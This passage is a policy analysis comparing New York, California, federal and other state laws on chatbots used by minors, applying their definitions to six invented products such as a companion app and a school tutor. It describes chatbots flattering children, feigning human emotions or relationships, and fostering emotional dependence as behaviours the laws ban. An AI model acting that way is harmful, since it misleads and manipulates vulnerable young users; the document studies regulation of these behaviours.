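The state published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the rules would still take effect on January 1, 2027, and asked for at least twelve months after publication. The state had replied to an earlier request for more time by saying it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. EPIC and two other advocacy groups urged the state to strengthen the rules. The rules were still not final on the day of the hearing, less than ten weeks before companies would have to comply.

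### The KIDS Act and state laws

Congress may also decide how much of this state law stays in force. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in March 2026 that House members had added the SAFE Bots Act, which would set requirements for chatbots that interact with minors, to a larger bill called the KIDS Act. It also noted that the federal administration opposed some state efforts to regulate AI. Like the GUARD Act, the KIDS Act will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

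A federal law can override state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating the same subject. A bill that overrides state laws in effect has two scope definitions, one for the products that must follow the federal rules and one for the products that states may no longer regulate. If the second is broader, the bill removes state protections for some products without adding federal ones. For example, a law might place duties only on apps sold as companions but stop states from regulating any chatbot that talks with minors. Colorado could no longer require a general assistant to have a suicide protocol, and no federal rule would replace that requirement. A clause that overrode state laws only for products with federal duties would avoid this gap, but companies that make other chatbots would still have to deal with each state's definition and exemptions.

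## New laws in New York and California, autumn 2026

Two laws from autumn 2026 cover a wide class of chatbots and exempt few of them, whereas Connecticut and Colorado rely heavily on exemptions to exclude AI tutors. The new laws make most of their finer distinctions in the duties they impose. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, keeps SB 243's definition and requires operators to assess and limit the risks to minors. New York's S9051B, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. It bans twelve groups of features unless the operator has established that the user is an adult.

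### New York's broad category

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system doesn't need a persona, a memory or any ability to meet social needs. The category covers recipe assistants as well as everything that meets Article 47's three-feature definition.

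The earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), used the same wording to define an "advanced chatbot". The legislature renamed the category without narrowing it. A tutoring company that read only the final bill's title could wrongly conclude that the law was about companion apps.

S9051B bans certain features, so an AI tutor can keep teaching minors if it has none of them. The twelve bans therefore determine how well the law separates tutors from companions.

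### The twelve groups of features

Three of the bans deal with dangerous content. A chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse. It may not encourage a minor to keep their conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid getting help. It may not produce sexually explicit material. A chatbot that tutors mathematics does not need to do any of this. The earlier version also banned encouraging "substantial physical harm to others", but the final law leaves that out, so this list does not cover urging a fifteen-year-old to attack a classmate.

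Another ban covers output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's "safety guardrails". The ban refers to the product's own guardrails, so it would do little to restrict a companion app that has very few.

Two bans concern deception. One forbids a chatbot from suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. The other forbids misleading minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", and the state can base its case on how "credulous and unthinking" minors would interpret the output. Because the first ban covers fictional characters, it could cause problems for language teaching. A chatbot that plays a waiter in Paris to teach French is suggesting that it is a human character, even if the pupil knows this is an exercise.

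The next five bans target the relationship between a chatbot and its user:

- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions unprompted, in questions or otherwise
- using what the user said about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in a previous session

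These rules would stop much of what companion apps do, but they would also affect ordinary teaching. A program that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" arguably implies a professional relationship. If a sixteen-year-old asked a general assistant which of two essay openings it preferred, the assistant could analyse both but not state a preference.

The memory rule applies between sessions even when they are less than twelve hours apart. If a pupil logs out at four o'clock and returns at five, the tutor may not use anything personal the pupil said in the earlier session, though the law doesn't define a session. The tutor can still use the fact that a pupil confuses numerators with denominators, since this is neither a health matter nor, on an ordinary reading, a personal one. It probably can't use a pupil's remark last week that they have dyslexia, but it could use the same information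 if the school had entered it, because the rule covers only what the chatbot learned from the user.

Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But the ban covers using such information, so a company could still store it unless another law prevented this.

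Under the last group, the attorney general can ban more design features by regulation if they simulate companionship or a relationship, or deceive minors. If a company designs around the list, as companion apps can under Article 47, New York can now ban the replacement feature without passing another statute. This is close to Casey and Lemley's advice to leave fixed definitions to regulators. But a tutoring company can't know which features will be banned next year.

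The bans also leave it unclear how often a chatbot may produce banned output before the company is in violation. They apply to "design features" that generate the listed output "at any point" in an interaction. If a company has trained its model not to flatter users and the model occasionally flatters them anyway, the company can argue that this is a malfunction rather than a design feature. The state could answer that the company released a model with a known tendency to flatter. The law has no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions, which was also a problem with AB 1064.

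Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

### New York's age rule

S9051B defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. With this definition alone, an operator could avoid the restrictions by not finding out users' ages. Section 1801 prevents that by allowing an operator to provide the banned features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used an approved method to determine this. A user who has not gone through an age check therefore gets the restricted chatbot.

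If a sixteen-year-old passes a proper age check as an adult, the operator can provide the full version until it has actual knowledge that the user is a minor.

The approved methods come from rules that the attorney general wrote for a separate law on social media feeds, the SAFE for Kids Act. They include a government ID, an image or video, and cross-checking an email address and phone number, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026). S9051B takes effect on January 1, 2027, but these rules don't take effect until January 25. In between, operators must use a reasonable method that guards against evasion. They may accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must also offer more than one method, at least one of which either doesn't rely on a government ID or lets the user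 stay anonymous to the operator.

A company whose chatbot has none of the banned features doesn't have to check anyone's age. A small tutoring company could therefore avoid the cost of age checks by making its tutor impersonal for everybody, including adult learners.

### New York's exemptions

The law exempts chatbots available solely for customer service, and those available solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. To qualify, both kinds must be unable to respond on subjects outside their purpose. The law also exempts systems that businesses use internally, whatever subjects they can respond on.

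The maker of a general assistant might win an exemption under Article 47 through its marketing, but it can't under S9051B, because the assistant responds on nearly any subject.

There is no exemption for education. The maker of a mathematics tutor with a strict filter could argue that explaining fractions is "technical assistance", but it might be better off letting the law cover the tutor. The topic limit, like Colorado's, discourages referring a pupil to a crisis line, while a covered tutor can make the referral and only has to avoid the banned features.

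The earlier version of the internal-use exemption included state and local government agencies, but the final version mentions only business entities. A public school would therefore have difficulty claiming the exemption, even for an assistant it offers only to its own pupils.

### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in May that the bill would effectively ban minors from using essential technology. Its memo, *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), criticized an earlier version of the bill, and only some of its objections apply to the law Hochul signed.

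| Objection in May | Does it apply to the final law? |
|---|---|
| The definition covers tutors, homework tools and language apps | Yes |
| Education has no exemption | Yes |
| Chatbots may not use "I", "my" or "me" | No, there is no ban on pronouns |
| A tutor may not say "I think you did a great job on that answer" | Yes, if this counts as a personal opinion |
| "How can I help you today?" is a banned emotional question | Probably not, since it doesn't ask about emotions |
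| The memory limit disrupts account preferences and accessibility features | Partly; most preferences are unaffected, but a disability that the user mentioned may be |
| The attorney general can add features without any limits | Partly; a new feature must simulate a relationship or deceive minors |
| Companies that only supply the language model are liable | Mostly not; the final text no longer names developers |
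| Companies get no chance to correct a mistake before facing penalties | Yes |
| Injured users can sue for punitive damages | No, the law relies on the attorney general to enforce it |

The council also complained that the age check contradicts the actual-knowledge standard and puts every user behind an "age verification wall". The check and the standard can work together, and adults can use the restricted version without proving their age, though they must prove it to use a chatbot with opinions.

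The council was right that the definition is far wider than the harm it targets. That matters less in a law that prohibits certain features than it would in one that kept minors off the product altogether. The council's point about "great job" is stronger, because the ban itself, not just the definition, affects harmless teaching.

Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, gives two reasons for covering more than companion apps in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*. The first is that more young people use general chatbots than AI companions, and general chatbots can do the same kinds of harm. The second is that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues supports the first reason. Common Sense Media cites no study for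 the second, but it is plausible and would justify covering a homework app that invites personal conversation.

Neither argument is a reason to stop a tutor from saying it thinks an answer is good. The sponsors didn't address tutors at the signing either. Senator Kristen Gonzalez said the law put "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", and Assemblymember Alex Bores called it the strongest such law in the country.

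### A tutor that remembers an exam

An AI tutor in New York could break the law by saying any one of these three sentences to a thirteen-year-old, though a good human teacher might say all of them: "I think you did a great job on that fraction. Last week you were worried about Friday's exam. Are you feeling better about it?"

The first is an opinion that the tutor presents as its own. It could also be flattery if the work was poor. The law doesn't define flattery, but the ordinary sense of the word doesn't include sincere praise for a correct answer. The tutor could avoid both problems by saying, "Correct, and you found the common denominator without a hint."

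The second sentence uses something the pupil said about their wellbeing in a previous session. Rewording it wouldn't help, because the ban is on using the information. It would be easier to justify the tutor remembering only that there was an exam on Friday, since this is mainly a fact about schoolwork.

The third is an unprompted question about emotions. If the pupil started today's session by saying they were still worried, the tutor could respond, but without drawing on last week's conversation.

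The company could therefore keep the mathematics and remove the personal touches. Most pupils would lose little, and the change would keep the tutor from gradually becoming a confidant. The penalties give the company a strong incentive to be cautious. The maximum is $25,000 per violation, so if the tutor sent this message to 1,000 pupils and a court counted each message as a violation, the company could owe $25 million. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

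S9051B has no provision for parental consent, so a parent who wants the tutor to ask about the exam can't turn on the feature.

### How Adam's Law came about

After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media, its sponsor, worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure that would have put rules for children's chatbots to California's voters. Child-safety groups and technology policy organisations criticised both the measure and the idea of bypassing the legislature. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Industry groups also disliked bypassing the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill unless amended, said the subject belonged there, where every interested group could take part.

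Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure, and legislators built on its framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) reports that the Senate set AB 2023 aside on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, SB 1119's author. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The bill's short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine.

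### What Adam's Law requires

The final text, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), adopts SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and its exemptions, so it probably covers general assistants too. It also exempts employers that provide a chatbot only to their own staff and colleges that provide one only for educational use. Schools don't get the same exemption, although nearly all their pupils are under 18 and most college students are adults.

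An operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the operator would mostly rely on an age signal from the phone or computer, based on the age entered at account setup. If the signal is missing, as it may be in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Draft state rules would not accept a user's own statement of age, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

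Operators that keep minors out must publish a description of how they check ages but have few other duties, while those that allow minors have many more. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must assess the risk that it will cause children physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them unlawfully. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They also need a crisis protocol, and if they find a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

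Four default settings restrict how minors use the product:

- The chatbot doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total chatting time is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Some of them resemble controls that OpenAI announced in 2025, which let parents turn off memory and be notified if ChatGPT detects that a teenager is in acute distress. The main difference is that memory will be off in California unless a parent turns it on.

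The law also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors. Some involve dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or violence. Others involve the chatbot's relationship with the child. It may not express romantic interest, claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or use praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Under this rule, a mathematics tutor can praise a correct answer, but calling a pupil a genius for adding two fractions might be disproportionate.

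An existing chatbot must have its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and then one every two years, with an extra audit before any major change that increases the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption covers most tutoring companies, but also most companies that make companion chatbots.

### A seventeen-year-old's study tool

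TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that uniform time limits and memory settings don't suit such a varied class of products. Because SB 243's definition includes general-purpose systems, it said, the rules also had to work for "general productivity assistants accessed by a 17-year-old for school work". TechNet saw little sense in prescribing the same limits for every product in advance, since the risk assessment was supposed to identify what each one needed.

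The Assembly committee reported this objection in July. The legislature then amended the bill twice in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The final law relaxes the memory rule for users aged 16 and 17. They can return to stored conversations, provided the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile of them, and the law appears to allow full memory by default if the operator has effective safeguards. But the final law is stricter on notifications, which it turns off by default all day, while the July text banned them only at certain hours.

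The time limits did not change. A seventeen-year-old working on an essay with a general assistant must take a break after an hour, though the law doesn't specify how long, and loses access after two hours in total. A parent can lift both limits, but only by linking an account. The limits remain for a pupil whose parent doesn't do this, and perhaps for one whose school set up the account. The Los Angeles school district nevertheless supported the bill.

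TechNet's objection is strongest against the time limit, because two hours of essay writing carries little of the risk the law is meant to reduce. An operator can't offer a longer limit for homework and a shorter one for personal conversation. Separate limits would fit the harm better, but someone would have to classify the conversations, and a state that wrote such limits into law might have to defend them as a content-based restriction on speech.

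Other changes addressed some of the industry's complaints. The July text required a risk assessment and an audit every year and allowed punitive damages. It also banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as those that validated the user in a way that impaired the user's autonomy. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called this subjective and asked the legislature to ban specific conduct instead. The ban on disproportionate praise is easier to understand, but "excessive" still leaves much to judgement. The legislature also removed SB 243's separate rules for known minors, which TechNet had said would overlap with the new ones.

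### The call for New York's approach

Some children's advocates thought California's bill was too weak on children's relationships with chatbots. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute said in July that they would support it only if it adopted elements of the New York bill, which the state's legislature had passed but Hochul had not yet signed. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The committee suggested that Padilla consider aligning the two bills.

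California's final law added rules on romance, special relationships and emotional reliance that were not in the July text. But a chatbot in California can still present itself as a child's platonic friend if it doesn't claim to be human, sentient or capable of emotion and avoids the other listed behaviours. In New York, a chatbot that called itself the child's friend would break the ban on implying a personal relationship.

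The advocates' approach would address companion apps sold to minors more directly, because those apps sell friendship. It would also restrict AI tutors more, unless California copied only the bans on friendship and intimacy and left out those on opinions and professional relationships.

### What each law asks of a general assistant

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant covered? | Yes | Probably |
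| Users of unknown age | Get none of the banned features | Get the protections for children |
| Personal opinions | Banned, even if the user asks | Allowed |
| Praise | No flattery | No excessive praise or flattery |
| Memory of schoolwork | Allowed | Off by default, with more freedom from age 16 |
| Memory of personal matters | Only within a session, for up to twelve hours | Off by default between conversations, with more freedom from age 16 |
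| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
| Can a parent relax the rules? | No | Yes, for memory, notifications and time |
| Risk assessments and audits | None | Both, with audits only for large companies until 2032 |
| Standard for banned behaviour | The operator may not provide the feature | The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
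| Can families sue under the law? | It gives them no right to | Yes, for actual harm |

New York regulates more of what the assistant says, while California regulates more of how the company designs and manages it. In New York, a teenager could study with the assistant all day, and it would remember what they said about algebra but not about a break-up. In California, the assistant would by default remember neither conversation with a fourteen-year-old, but it could offer an opinion on both subjects.

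California is also more tolerant of rare failures. If an assistant tells one child in a million that it loves them, its maker can point to its testing and filters as reasonable measures. In New York, the maker would have to argue that the reply didn't come from a design feature.

The message about the exam would probably be legal in California if a parent had turned memory on. The praise is proportionate, and asking how a pupil feels doesn't by itself encourage the pupil to rely on the tutor emotionally.

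Both laws give companies some reason to exclude minors. In California, excluding them removes most of the duties. In New York, a company could decide that excluding minors is safer than training its assistant never to express an opinion. But New York also lets a company keep minors without assessments, parental controls or audits if it makes the assistant impersonal enough.

### Rules and lawsuits since the signings

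NetChoice sued New York's attorney general on November 23 over the SAFE for Kids rules for social media feeds, arguing that they interfere with how platforms arrange speech and burden adults' privacy (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026). The suit does not challenge S9051B, but it could affect chatbots because S9051B borrows its age-check methods from those rules. If a court blocked the rules, operators would presumably still have to check ages under S9051B's interim standard, which applies while the borrowed rules are not in effect.

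A challenge to S9051B itself would probably focus on its duties. The main definition doesn't depend on what a chatbot talks about, so it avoids the problem that NetChoice has exploited in social media laws. But the topic limits in the exemptions do depend on subject matter, and the bans on opinions and flattery depend on what the chatbot says. The American Innovators Network, a group for startups, had already warned that California's July wording on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment. Assembly committee staff thought the state could stop an AI system that is "operating on its own" without violating anyone's right to speak, but acknowledged that no authoritative ruling had settled the point.

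California's law also leaves a six-month gap in most rules for minors. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, SB 243's rules for known minors end, including the three-hourly reminders and the limits on sexual content. Most of the rules that replace them do not begin until July 1. In the meantime, operators in California must still have a suicide protocol and tell users that a chatbot is not human if they might be misled.

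## Six products tested against the definitions

The table below applies eight tests to the six invented products from the first section. "EU list" means the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and "GUARD Act" means the version the Senate committee reported in May 2026. Idaho's law, which takes effect in July 2027, represents the state laws that cover software simulating human conversation.

No court or regulator has applied any of the tests to these products, so all 48 answers are interpretations of the texts. "Covered" and "not covered" mean one interpretation is clearly stronger. "Unclear" means a company and a regulator would each have a reasonable argument.

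| Test | Companion app | General assistant | School tutor | Homework helper | Game character | Talking toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA's factors | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| UK audience test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU list | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| New York, Article 47 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
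| California, SB 243 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| GUARD Act | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Idaho | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York, S9051B | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Article 47 comes closest to sorting the products by how they behave. It covers the companion app, the homework helper and the toy, which all ask about feelings unprompted, and leaves out the other three. But only 60,000 of the 5.1 million minors who use the six products use the ones it covers.

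### The general assistant

Most of the remaining minors use the general assistant, so its column matters most. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls SB 243's definition "slightly broader" than Article 47's because it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions. Of the six products, only the assistant clearly moves from "not covered" under Article 47 to "covered" under SB 243. That change raises the share of minors using a covered product from about 1% to about 99%.

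The answer for SB 243 has some outside support. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the definition covers it, unless an exemption applies. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, also warned that the definition was broad. A court could still disagree with both.

Article 47's definition could cover the assistant if the word "emotion-based" were removed. Virginia's HB 635, a 2026 bill, copied the three features but required only that the questions be unprompted. Most bills on this model also require them to be emotion-based, according to Gluck and Fryc's chart. A general assistant that offers to draft a reply to a user's sister has asked an unprompted question. It also has a memory and discusses personal matters when users raise them. HB 635 would have barred minors from any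 companion chatbot capable of certain harmful behaviour, so 5 million minors could have lost access to their assistant.

In Idaho, as in Colorado, the assistant's maker could rely on the word "primarily", because people also use the product to get work done. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* separately exempts tools for developers, for businesses and on narrow topics. The legislature would hardly have needed those exemptions if doing useful work were enough to take a chatbot outside the definition. The exemptions therefore suggest that the Act covers the assistant, though legislatures sometimes add exemptions just to be safe.

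### The two tutors

The school tutor meets COPPA's test and the UK code's audience test simply because children use it. A company that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions may still fall outside the UK code for other reasons.

Most of the other answers for the tutor depend on its filter. A product that can discuss only mathematics can hardly meet a user's social needs, although a lawyer might argue that patient encouragement is a social need for a lonely child. The filter also brings the tutor within the narrow-purpose exclusion in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) and Idaho's exemption for narrow topics. Idaho's exemption has no condition about self-harm, so the tutor could give a pupil a crisis line without risking the exemption. The answer under New York's S9051B is unclear because the maker would have to show that teaching fractions is "technical assistance".

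The homework helper is also a study aid, but it falls under nearly every definition. Article 47 includes platonic relationships, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, so a product that acts as a friendly older student can qualify without any romance. The company might claim that the product is primarily for "research" assistance, but a program that asks how a child feels is unlikely to qualify for that exemption.

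Under COPPA, a child can keep using the homework helper if a parent consents. Under the GUARD Act, the company would lose all its users, because they are all minors and minors could not use a companion. Relying on the parents' accounts would not solve this, because the bill requires each individual who uses a companion to have an account and requires the company to verify that the user is an adult.

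### The talking toy

The toy would have the same problem under the GUARD Act, since its users are aged 4 to 8. In California and Idaho, the answer depends on each state's exemption for voice devices, and the two exemptions look much alike in a summary.

Bass, Berry & Sims describes stand-alone devices that process voice commands as outside SB 243, but the full text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) exempts them only if they meet certain conditions. The bear remembers past conversations and calls itself the child's friend, so it fails the condition against sustaining a relationship and probably the one against eliciting emotional responses.

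Idaho has no such conditions. It exempts software "designed to function as a speaker and voice command interface" or as a voice-activated assistant for a consumer device. The toy's maker could argue that the bear qualifies because it listens and answers through a speaker. The state could reply that a playmate is not a command interface. If the maker won, Idaho's law would cover the homework helper's conversations with a sixteen-year-old but not the bear's conversations with a four-year-old.

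The EU's list of high-risk uses does not mention toys either. But under the AI Act, AI can also count as high-risk if it is in a product that another EU safety law covers, and toys have such a law. The bear could therefore be high-risk if an outside body had to assess it before sale.

### The same products after a small redesign

Suppose each company now makes one change to its product. A well-drafted definition should stop covering a product only if the change makes children safer.

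| Product | Change | Tests it might escape | Effect on children's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Forgets everything when a conversation ends | Article 47 and perhaps SB 243 | Uncertain |
| General assistant | Marketed to businesses, but still open to anyone | Perhaps Idaho's law | None |
| School tutor | Stops recording mistakes | Perhaps the EU list | None, and it teaches less well |
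| Homework helper | Responds only on school subjects and drops its questions about feelings | Article 47, SB 243 and perhaps the GUARD Act, Idaho's law and S9051B | It stops being a confidant |
| Game character | The innkeeper becomes a "Story Guide" that says it is software | Perhaps the GUARD Act | Very little |
| Talking toy | Sold as a "learning speaker" | Perhaps Idaho's law | None |

After its redesign, the companion app no longer falls under Article 47 because it lacks one of the three features the definition requires. It also falls outside SB 243 if that law treats the ability to sustain a relationship as a requirement rather than an example. The redesigned app can still flatter its users and make them feel guilty for leaving.

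New marketing would help the assistant's maker most in Idaho, where it could claim the exemption for tools "primarily designed and marketed" for businesses, though it would have to show that the design matched the marketing. The same advertisements would have helped under the GUARD Act's original purpose test but would help much less under the committee's version.

Idaho's law may also exempt companion apps that require a paid subscription. The exemption covers services open only to "individuals who have entered into a commercial agreement" or a comparable business contract with the operator. Such an app could argue that all its users have entered into a commercial agreement. The word "individuals" supports that argument, but a court would probably limit the clause to business customers because of the words around it.

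New York's S9051B covers the game character whether or not the innkeeper is renamed, but renaming still matters because the law bans posing as a human character. The game's maker has never asked players' ages, so it would have to start checking them or change the innkeeper. Few twelve-year-olds believe that an innkeeper in a fantasy game is real, so turning the character into a Story Guide would do little to protect them.

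The homework helper's redesign is the most valuable, because it ends the nightly conversations about the child's life. The change should take the product out of Article 47 and probably out of SB 243. But Idaho requires a "narrow and discrete topic", and the whole school curriculum may be too broad to count as one. The company could split the product into a history app, a biology app and so on. That would strengthen its case in Idaho but wouldn't make any child safer.

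A maker can also improve a general assistant's safeguards for minors without changing whether SB 243 covers it. Google says it prevents its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion with users under 18, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the policy staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). If the test assistant adopted these safeguards, it would have a better argument under the GUARD Act. SB 243 would still cover it, because the definition refers to any user's social needs and the assistant could still meet an adult's.

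None of the six changes would alter the result of the UK test, because children would still use all the products. Companies therefore cannot escape the test by relabelling a product or by improving it. A law with such a broad definition has to reward improvement through the duties it imposes. S9051B does this to some extent, because a company that removes the banned features does not have to check ages.

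### Virginia's case for covering every chatbot

JCOTS published its report in August 2026 after the legislature asked it to study two chatbot bills. It recommends a definition that includes all AI chatbots, whatever their makers sell them for, mainly because people also use chatbots that aren't companion apps for companionship. JCOTS cites a British survey in which 79% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the favourite, at 78%. One of the survey's authors concluded that a law about "companion products" would "miss most of the actual use". The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

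The British survey has the same weakness as Common Sense Media's 72% figure, because teenagers may have understood "companion" differently. A six-month study that JCOTS cites gives a better reason to include study tools and assistants. Participants often began with a task and gradually formed a more intimate relationship with the chatbot, and some became dependent on it.

JCOTS suggests exempting products whose makers demonstrate adequate safeguards in a risk assessment, or products whose structure limits the danger. Examples of the second kind are a chatbot that nobody can use for more than three hours continuously and one that does not carry conversations over between visits. JCOTS would not exempt chatbots based on their use, such as customer service.

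These structural exemptions are the weakest part of the proposal. The companion app could end every session after two hours and 59 minutes, let the user start again immediately, and claim the exemption. The school tutor could do the same, so the time limit would not distinguish between them. The memory condition would favour a companion app that discards past conversations over a tutor that records a pupil's mistakes. JCOTS offers both conditions only as examples, and a legislature could choose better ones.

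An exemption based on a risk assessment could separate the two products, but a competent reviewer would have to read the assessment. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement such a law. It suggests that companies file their assessments with the state's behavioural health department, which would consult other agencies, companies and academics on guidance.

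SB 796, one of the bills JCOTS studied, shows that a broad definition and a size threshold can work badly together. Its definition could include general assistants, but it applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users. Of the six test products, the bill would have covered only the general assistant. Although its title included "Companion Chatbots", it would have missed the companion app, which has 200,000 users.

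### ITIF's case for separating companions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, recommends nearly the opposite. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises legislators to distinguish systems specifically designed to simulate human relationships from general chatbots, and to exempt uses such as retail. ITIF argues that a shop's chatbot poses a negligible risk of emotional dependence, so rules to prevent it would burden the shop without any benefit. It criticises the original CHAT Act, a federal bill about AI companions, for wording that would also have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri.

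ITIF prefers the CHAT Act 2.0, introduced in July 2026, which puts chatbots into tiers. The earlier version banned minors from using companions unless a parent registered. The new one relies instead on self-reported ages, a parent's contact details and protective settings.

The strongest objection to ITIF's approach is that it relies on what the maker intended, but children can use a general assistant as a companion anyway. ITIF's own advice on suicide shows the difficulty, because it would place extra restrictions on general-purpose chatbots that are not built to handle conversations about self-harm safely. A law following this advice would have to cover more products in its suicide rules than in its relationship rules.

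ITIF does not separate tutors from companions either. Its earlier article, *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, cites "AI companion tutors" that give students personal, non-judgemental help as an example of what companions can offer. The homework helper fits that description well. A legislator using ITIF's definition would have to decide whether to treat it as a companion or a tutor.

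### Other proposals

Gluck and Fryc compare definitions in their chart for the Future of Privacy Forum but don't recommend any. In February, before the Senate committee rewrote the GUARD Act, they listed it last among the companion definitions, as the narrowest. The committee's version covers every test product that Article 47 covers, and perhaps the general assistant and the game character as well. Legislators who copy a definition from a chart need to check which version of the bill it describes.

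Common Sense Media supports banning companion-like features for minors across all advanced chatbots. It prefers New York's bill, which it says was a joint effort with the state's attorney general. A ban this broad avoids having to decide which products are companions. The objection is that some of the banned features are harmless in certain products, such as the innkeeper.

*Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), written for a technology trade association, called the same bill's definitions vague and subjective and proposed covering only users under 13, the same age limit as COPPA. But the test assistant is for ages 13 and up, and teenagers were the users in most of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Of the six products, only the toy has no users aged 13 or over.

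Sepe also objected that the bill conflicted with Article 47. The final New York State Senate version leaves Article 47 in force, so a company has to apply both definitions. S9051B uses Article 47's description of an AI companion but omits its exemptions. A tool marketed for office work could be exempt from the reminders required by the 2025 law but still be subject to the 2026 law's restrictions on what it says to minors.

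The IEEE, an engineering organisation that sets technical standards, published a recommended practice on "emulated empathy" in 2026. According to JCOTS, it applies to general-purpose AI in settings from schools to workplaces. Emulated empathy is closer to the suspected cause of attachment than a product's name or marketing is. But a law that used it as a definition could cover any AI tutor that responds kindly to a frustrated pupil.

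### Wide with scaled duties, or narrow and strict

Virginia's approach has a wide scope, with duties scaled to risk. All chatbots would need a crisis protocol and a visible notice that they are not human. By default they would also limit flattery and avoid romance, and users would need an account to switch on more intimate features. Parents could adjust the settings for a child. The school tutor could work under most of these rules, although JCOTS also suggests that the default chatbot avoid personal pronouns, which would make some lessons stilted.

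The earlier invented figures for crisis conversations give a rough idea of the benefit of covering more products. The companion app had 1,530 harmful conversations a year and the general assistant had 4,180. A ban on minors using the app would prevent 1,530 if it worked perfectly. A duty to improve safeguards on both products would prevent as many if it reduced harmful conversations by 27%. For comparison, safety instructions reduced failures of many kinds by about 42% in the SAFE-Teen simulations.

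Scaled duties still require definitions, because the duties have to become stricter at some point. A company that would have argued about whether its product was a companion will argue about its tier instead. The homework helper's maker would ask for the tutor's tier, and officials would have to examine memory, personality and questions about feelings much as they do under Article 47. Mistakes would matter less, however, because a product in the wrong tier would still be subject to some duties and could usually stay on the market.

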